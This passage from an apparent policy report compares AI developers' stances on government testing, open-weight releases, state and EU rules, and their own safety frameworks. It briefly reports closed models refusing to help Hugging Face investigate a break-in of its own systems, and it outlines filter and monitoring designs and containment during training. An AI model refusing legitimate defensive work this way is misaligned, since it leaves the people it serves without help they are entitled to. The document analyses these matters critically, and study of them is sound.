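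A veto's value would also depend on the quality of the tests behind it. If nobody can reliably measure loss of control, an agency with a veto might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and let its developer cite the approval in its defence. A release veto also would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which took place before any release decision.

These are reasons to design a veto carefully, but without one, OpenAI's evaluation cannot stop a release. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and recommends that the developer withhold the model. The developer could disagree, publish the finding with its reply, and release the model the same day without breaking the evaluation rules. It would still face the risk that customers may leave and victims may later sue.

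Khan thought this combination of publicity and liability would work for most risks but would be weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic. The decision before release matters even more for an open-weight model, because the developer could not withdraw it if CAISI turned out to be right.

The deadline further weakens the evaluation, because developers could release untested models when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She noted that a draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, and she expected CAISI to struggle mainly with hiring experts, whom the industry pays far more. CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reported.

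Mowshowitz doubted that the missing veto would matter much in an extreme case. He argued that if the results were alarming enough, the government would use whatever powers it had and the major developers would cooperate. In a similar case that summer, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government, hoping to avoid an export-control order like the one that had frozen Anthropic's models, according to Axios. OpenAI released the model publicly after tests and negotiations with the Commerce Department.

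So the government can delay a release without a formal veto, at least when the developer wants to cooperate and the model is closed. But it had no settled standards or deadlines when it did this, and Lehane himself complained in July that the federal process was undefined. A veto with written criteria and a right of appeal might suit companies better than improvised pressure.

In September, Lehane wrote that governments should set shared safety standards for when to slow or stop development, and that OpenAI would halt any system it could not adequately safeguard. He did not say who could make a company stop if it refused.

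## Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta: the case for open weights

OpenAI and Google focused mostly on who should test the most capable models. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were more worried that the US government would restrict open-weight models. They made their case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft and 24 other organisations published on 24 July. Nearly 200 startups had made the same appeal to the White House a day earlier, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

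### The argument of the letter

The signatories first argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying a frontier developer's prices for every task. They recommend keeping the largest models for the hardest problems and running cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. But running Muse Spark Open at home requires two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so most customers will probably rent the model from a hosting company.

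Hosting also gives the clearest example of the second claim, about competition. Seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. They all run the same model, so they have to compete on things like price and speed, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. The signatories expect similar competition among makers of chips and applications.

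The third claim is that open weights give customers more control. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own servers, keep patient records there and adapt the model to its own work. It also avoids depending on a single supplier. Some customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models when export controls took them offline. With downloaded weights, they could have kept working.

On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect and simulate attacks. Their best example is Hugging Face, which turned to an open model after closed ones refused to analyse the July break-in. The model was Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The episode shows that refusals can hinder defenders. Publishing weights is one remedy,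 but a closed developer could also give vetted security teams a less restricted version, although those teams would need approval before an emergency.

Finally, the signatories argue that open models may be safer because more people can examine them. They say closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that if a few companies supply everyone, one failure can affect a large part of the economy. The Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI's test environment, gives this some support.

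The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that a ban would be the wrong response, and ask instead for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits closed models better than open ones, because a developer can restrict a closed model the same day someone demonstrates a serious harm, but can't recall weights it has already released.

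They also want the federal government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, leave ordinary distillation alone, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They do not say what evidence would show that a restriction is no longer premature.

### Who signed, and when

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, the security company CrowdStrike and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

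Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk's companies signed because more signatories were added after launch. The Next Web reported at launch that SpaceX had not signed, though Musk had replied to Huang's post with "This has my full support." The later list on Microsoft's website includes SpaceX, which owns xAI, but does not list xAI separately. SpaceXAI also became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open research and win regulatory support for open models.

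No signatory promised to publish a model, so companies that sell closed models could sign without changing anything they did.

### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta has changed its release policy more than any other signatory. It built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, the last of which, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. By July, Mark Zuckerberg was saying that Meta had to be careful about what it open-sourced because superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human ability, would bring new risks (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

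Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. It was Meta's first model without open weights, according to *Muse Spark* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Artificial Analysis gave the model 52 points on its index, behind only one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Zuckerberg promised at the launch that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

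He began to keep that promise on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models for personal computers. A 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared alongside the models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). In it, he wrote that Meta could resume open releases now that its Superintelligence Labs, the division it had set up in 2025, were "up and running". The explanation in April was about safety rather than organisation. Both may be true, but outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

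Meta's new open model, Muse Glimmer, was much better than the company's last one but far below its best model. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Glimmer 35 points, compared with 14 for Maverick, the largest Llama 4 model it listed, and 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed.

The gap narrowed on October 12th, when Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it described as its most capable series. Meta offered it only through its own sales channels, such as its paid interface for developers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

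Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name, so the model that was 22 points above Glimmer in August was now free to download. Meta already had a newer closed version, Muse Spark 1.3, by early September, and Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "a much larger and more advanced class of models", according to ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

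Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in its own framework. That could explain why Meta thought it was safe to publish in October what it had withheld in the spring. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report only "soon", so outsiders could not see the complete evidence before the release became irreversible.

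Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This is a check on his power, but a limited one, because he controls the company and so has great influence over who sits on the board.

His main argument in the essay is about the balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win bad cases, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer. He thinks the same applies to cybersecurity: one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but a whole society with such tools would repair its systems.

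This is a better argument for wide access than for open weights. Meta could give billions of people access to a closed model, and Zuckerberg plans free versions of its products for that purpose. Open weights also make users independent of Meta, which could otherwise change or withdraw a model. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted a critic who supported shared access to open-source AI but still said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

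### What the other companies have published

Google supports open weights, but the Gemma models it publishes are much smaller and less capable than the best Gemini models it sells. In August Artificial Analysis found that Gemma 4 31B did worse on most measures than Muse Glimmer, which is about the same size. In late October Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index.

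OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI said the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model it had released that April. Two days later, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 and did not release its weights.

xAI has tended to publish models after replacing them. It released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when its flagship was already Grok 4. Anyone could then study an older Grok, but xAI's paying customers still had the better model to themselves.

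Microsoft's open Phi models are even smaller. Phi-4, whose weights Microsoft published in January 2025, has 14 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as Muse Spark Open. Microsoft has relied largely on OpenAI's closed models to serve its most demanding customers, so it has had few frontier models of its own to publish or withhold.

Nvidia is the exception, because it publishes its main Nemotron models and does not depend on selling access to a better closed one. On 15 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) called Nvidia's new Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading US open-weight model, with 26 points on its index. Meta made the same claim for Muse Spark Open that day, and the ranking may not yet have included Meta's model. Artificial Analysis had revised the index since August, so Nemotron's score can't be compared with Glimmer's 35.

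### Below the frontier or at it

The letter's wording allows two different positions. The advice to save the largest models for the hardest problems suits a company that publishes small models and sells large ones. The claim that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers' goes further, because an open model a generation behind may not be enough if attackers can get access to the best models.

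Huang goes further than OpenAI, which mainly defends open models that are less capable than frontier models. In his post he called for both "frontier closed models and frontier open models". Zuckerberg's language is similar to Huang's, but Meta is closer to OpenAI in practice because it promises only "some" open models and keeps Muse Wonder closed. Musk endorsed Huang's post without saying whether xAI would publish its own best model.

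Zuckerberg also weakens the case for opening frontier models. He expects society to stay safe partly because the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. The advantage in models would disappear if developers published their best models as soon as they finished them.

The signatories are also divided on testing. OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google want compulsory tests for the most capable models, and Hassabis explicitly includes open ones. Microsoft and xAI have agreed to voluntary tests by CAISI, and Nvidia has agreed to outside assessments under the White House accord. Meta would give the government early access but opposes a fixed review period for every model.

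Under Zuckerberg's version of early access, government engineers would use checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model came out. He argues that delaying American releases by even a month could end the country's lead. The plan would give defenders a useful head start, but it cannot replace testing the finished model, because later training can add abilities that a checkpoint lacks.

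The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, The Straits Times reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions. If that remains the policy, a developer that wants a government check before publishing weights may be unable to get one.

### Are weights like source code?

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. Programmers around the world can read the code, find mistakes and fix them. The signatories conclude that openness may make AI safer too.

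The Heartbleed flaw is an example of how this works. In 2014 researchers found that OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, did not properly check the length of certain messages, which let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Once someone had noticed the faulty code, other programmers could see why it was wrong and correct it, though by then it had been public for about two years.

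Nobody can read the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open in this way, because they are numbers and no single one makes the model help with a cyberattack. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but they find most problems by running it and observing what it does. They can do some of this testing on a closed model too.

Having the weights still helps researchers considerably. They can measure what happens inside the model, retrain it to see how easily its refusals disappear, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. The developer of a closed model can block such work or retire the model. The signatories are therefore right that open weights allow more scrutiny, but the problems it finds are less likely to be fully fixed.

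Fixes also spread differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. Suppose researchers discover that a certain kind of question gets Muse Spark Open to plan a break-in. Meta can train and publish a better version, and a hospital that uses the model for billing will probably switch, but a criminal will keep the old copy. Users have to install open-source patches too, but the owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch because the flaw puts that owner at risk, whereas a dangerous model puts people other than its holder at risk.

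Zuckerberg wrote that people can "easily upgrade" open systems to the most secure version, but this helps only if they choose to upgrade. Nvidia's reply, which Axios quoted, is more persuasive. The company accepts that people can weaken an open model's safeguards but says that closed systems can be misused too, and that defenders lose time when they cannot run and adapt advanced AI themselves. On this view, defenders can use open models to repair software so that criminals with an older model find fewer weaknesses, which makes recalling that model unnecessary.

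The reply is weaker for biology because, as Amodei argued, defences there take much longer to build. Zuckerberg proposes other protections against biological risks, including tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He also writes that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples emerge, but by then a model that helped cause them might already be on thousands of computers.

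## Meta and xAI: resistance to state and European rules

Meta and xAI have resisted binding rules that most of their rivals accepted. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters. Meta complained that European officials were asking for more than the law required. xAI later sued California over a law on training data and Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems. It mostly wants to keep its training data secret and to decide for itself how Grok answers questions.

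### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. The code, which 13 independent experts drafted, explains how to meet those duties. Reuters (2025) reported that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while the chapter on safety and security is for providers of the most advanced models.

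Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

The companies all responded to the same code, so their answers are easier to compare than their positions on American bills, whose text keeps changing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Nvidia is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

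Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

Kaplan's point about scope explains Meta's decision not to sign better than uncertainty does, because a company that stays out gives up the legal certainty that signing offers. If the code asks for more than the Act does, Meta can save itself work by complying with the Act alone, at the risk that regulators will read the Act more strictly than its lawyers do.

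Publishing weights doesn't seem enough alone to explain Meta's refusal to sign. Meta was still publishing the weights of its main models at the time, and a developer can't monitor copies that other people run, but Mistral also publishes weights and signed all three chapters.

xAI said that it "supports AI safety" when it announced that it would sign the safety chapter, according to The Standard. The chapters it left out deal partly with what goes into a model, which is also the subject of its lawsuit in California.

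The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Since then, Meta has had to be ready to defend its own method of compliance to a regulator that can fine it. The same is true of xAI on transparency and copyright, while companies that signed the full code can use it to show how they comply.

### California's training-data law

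California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary must cover the datasets' sources, owners and approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include personal data or copyrighted works. Developers do not have to publish the weights, the system's design or the data itself.

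*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. She might learn from a summary which dataset to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

xAI sued in December 2025, and the next month it asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that developers compete to find good data that their rivals are not using, so the summary would give those rivals a roadmap. Trade secrets are a form of property, and xAI said that forcing it to publish them without payment would violate the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. It also called the summary compelled speech, and objected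 that the law does not make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail developers must give.

The company added that consumers care about how a model performs, not which data trained it. That is probably true of most customers, but the illustrator might care a great deal about the data even if she doesn't use Grok.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction in early March. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had relied instead on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He did not rule that the law was constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw "a distinct possibility"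 that xAI would win, but this was not enough for an injunction.

Mondaq noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing. This suggests that a developer can comply without revealing much, but it may also mean that the summaries are too general for the public to learn much from them.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Much of the appeal turns on what kind of speech a training summary is. American courts are usually strict about laws that force people to speak, but they allow many purely factual disclosures about products, such as calorie counts on menus. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the summaries help customers choose between models and are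 therefore "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supported the law. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

xAI compared its dataset information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compared the summary to an ingredient label, according to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*. The label is the closer comparison, because the law does not ask for the data or the training method. But if xAI has found a source that nobody else uses, even its name could help a competitor.

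At a hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or insure. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and publish a summary of how they managed the risk. If they learned that a system had probably caused such discrimination, they would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000.

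xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that developers make editorial choices throughout training, when they select data, reward some answers over others and write a model's standing instructions. xAI says it makes these choices so that Grok will seek the truth even when the answer is politically incorrect, and that Colorado would force it to retrain Grok to promote the state's views on race and fairness.

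xAI's best evidence was an exemption in the Colorado law's definition of discrimination, which let companies use AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI argued that the state was therefore banning only the discrimination it disliked.

The speech argument is less convincing for the decisions that the law mainly covered. Suppose a bank uses Grok to rank loan applicants, and Grok ranks one ethnic group lower for reasons unrelated to repayment. If xAI fixed the ranking, it would change a score that the bank uses privately, and that score is hard to describe as xAI's opinion. The argument would be stronger if the state tried to change Grok's essays on racial justice, but the law's duty of care applied to Grok's output only when it was a basis for an important decision about someone.

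Some of xAI's evidence of bias in other models is also weak. It cited a blogger who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Only Grok's answer was to drive. xAI suggested that the others had "some form of eco-bias", but they may have failed to account for the car needing to be at the pump.

xAI made a separate objection to the disclosure duties. Developers and academics already publish much of the same information, it argued, and Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. If the first point is right, the duties may be unnecessary, but they should also be fairly cheap to meet. For the second, xAI pointed to a federal plan to test Chinese models for censorship. Anthropic and OpenAI also want outside testing, though of dangerous abilities rather than bias.

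xAI's complaint about conflicting rules was partly that Colorado was regulating business in other states. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so its rules could apply if a resident applied for a job in Nevada and the employer used Grok to sort the applications. xAI has no offices in Colorado, but it has customers there, and the law covered only developers that did business in the state.

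xAI also called the law too vague. By its reading, even a judge who used an AI system to list job applicants' names and grades in a spreadsheet might bring the system under the law, because the judge would use the list to decide whom to hire.

Finally, xAI argued that state rules endanger America's lead in AI. It quoted the White House and several think tanks on why that lead matters, but their statements are not evidence that Colorado's duties would slow American companies. A Chinese company doing business in Colorado would have faced the same duties.

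### The Justice Department and the replacement law

The Justice Department asked to join xAI's case on 24 April. It had never before intervened in a challenge to a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). President Trump had criticised the Colorado law in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. According to his order in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal-protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is important to the public. The Justice Department therefore argued that the law denied people equal protection, because it required companies to prevent even unintentional disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. It claimed that businesses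 would have to adjust their AI systems by race and sex to remove unequal results, even when no court had found those results unlawful.

Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of the law, which its attorney general, Philip Weiser, had said in 2025 was "really problematic" and needed fixing. On 27 April the court barred him from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its detailed rules. No such request had appeared on the docket by mid-November, and no court has decided whether any of xAI's claims are right.

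In May Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189. The new law drops the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

xAI got much of what it wanted without a ruling. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on legislators, but Colorado's leaders had been trying to change the law for two years. In March, before xAI sued, a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis proposed removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and narrowing the disclosures. xAI describes this proposal in its complaint.

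### Would a national law satisfy them?

A single federal law that displaced state rules could remove the objection that those rules differ. xAI quoted Trump's call for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its Colorado complaint, but to support its case against the state, not as its own proposal.

A federal law would not remove the complaint about compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' view that AI transparency laws across the country could be in danger if the Ninth Circuit accepts xAI's speech argument in the California case. The laws at risk could include the state safety laws that Anthropic and OpenAI support, and the publication duties in OpenAI's blueprint if Congress adopted them. A decision based only on xAI's trade-secret argument would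 threaten these rules much less.

Meta's main worry about American rules is delay. Mark Zuckerberg's objection to a fixed review period would apply equally to state and federal laws. Meta signed the voluntary White House accord, but that does not show which binding duties the company would accept.

Elon Musk's position is less clear. He has long called for AI regulation, and he praised Demis Hassabis's plan, which would eventually require safety tests much more burdensome than posting a summary of training data. Musk does not appear to have explained how his praise fits with xAI's lawsuits.

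One possible explanation is that he wants rules against catastrophic risks but not rules about bias or data. That would fit xAI's choice in Europe, where it accepted the safety chapter but not the other two. Neither of the state laws xAI challenged was mainly about catastrophic risk. Accepting only the safety chapter also suits xAI's business, since safety rules need not require it to reveal where its data came from. But if xAI wins on free speech grounds in California, other developers could use the same argument against laws that make them disclose safety risks.

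## What the companies' own safety policies require

No federal law specifies when a frontier developer must hold back a dangerous model, so the decision still depends mostly on the safety framework each company writes for itself. Each company chooses which dangers its framework covers, judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the rules later.

### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) began in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The current versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* date from April 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a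 nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve policies, including xAI's.

| Company | Version | Dangers covered | Response to a dangerous model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Filters, access controls and monitoring, explained in public risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
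| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Tighter security for the weights and limits on deployment | Internal governance bodies |
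| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | The model must meet Meta's release thresholds | Company leaders, with a review by independent directors |
| xAI | 2025 | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | Refusals and filters, judged partly by benchmark scores | The company |

The policies require little outside review. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report, with published findings, if a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a public or private review of all or part of a report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits Google to involving outside parties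 "where required or appropriate".

According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's April update added new capability levels and raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, but the governance section is thin and Google still relies mainly on its own judgement. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rarely specifies how confident it must be that a safeguard works, so a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% could both count as working.

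In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. It includes risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control, which the older Preparedness Framework does not track as separate categories. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

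### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. If a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and Anthropic's filters were not good enough, the company had to delay the model.

The 24 February rewrite split Anthropic's policy into two parts. The first contains the measures that the company expects to take regardless of what other companies do. The second contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone.

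Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

But any company can make this argument. OpenAI could cite Google as its reason not to stop, and Google could cite Anthropic, even if all three would prefer to stop together.

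The duty to delay still applies in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must match their protections before going ahead.

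Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is also when a race would be most dangerous. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but every company already has that freedom.

Anthropic's argument about competitors may be right, but the timing invited suspicion because the company adopted it just as the old rules were about to become more demanding. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for AI research. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed it.

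In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and reports on its own progress. Its bug bounty pays hundreds of outsiders to look for ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, and one goal was to build a system that could match the bounty at this by January 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal, after comparing the system with the bounties it had run since April. The target is specific and useful, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

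### OpenAI's terms for slowing or stopping

As written, OpenAI's rules are stricter. A model reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could open entirely new routes to severe harm. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

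OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

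Suppose a careless rival releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a similar model with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI has to wait unless it publicly invokes the exception. Anthropic has no fixed duty to wait, but if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

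Both companies can amend their policies, so their promises are less firm than a law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes a list of them.

### A model that can break into networks

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems and write working attacks without human help would probably have a Critical cyber capability. Google and Meta also list cyberattacks among the dangers that call for extra protection.

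Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, which is surprising because its June case for compulsory testing rested mainly on the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview. Anthropic can still discuss the danger in its risk reports and restrict a model that is good at hacking. But unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's has no set response that a cyber finding would trigger by itself.

OpenAI soon had to apply its rules to Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in had made stronger monitoring and containment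 during training more urgent.

In the meantime, according to Axios, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was preparing its latest models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

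Astra went from a possible Critical rating to a first release in 27 days. The framework led OpenAI to pause training and limit access, but OpenAI also decided for itself that the new safeguards were good enough.

Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. In its June system card, the safety report published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To cross it, a model must be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could save such a team months of work without crossing the threshold. Anthropic had revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the system card, to match the danger it was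 most worried about.

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, 9to5Google reported. By 18 November, Google had rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### When filters block defenders

Filters for hacking requests are difficult to design because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A hospital's security team may need to test a repair with the same working attack that a criminal would use to get in. In July, for example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in to its own systems.

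In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan for filtering that allowed exceptions. One program would check each request and the model's answer as the model wrote it, and could stop the answer partway through. Afterwards, a cheap model would look for anything suspicious in conversations and a stronger one would examine what it found. Anthropic would also search for new tricks that got past the filters and retrain the filters in response. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for looser filters, and Anthropic would judge how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. The current policy still allows such exemptions.

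This would help the hospital only if it had applied before the attack. It also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, which favors large security companies over small clinics and independent researchers.

### The research threshold and METR's review

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, the most important one in its policy. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress has roughly doubled and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the change.

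In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their training methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A doubled rate would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result would be an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

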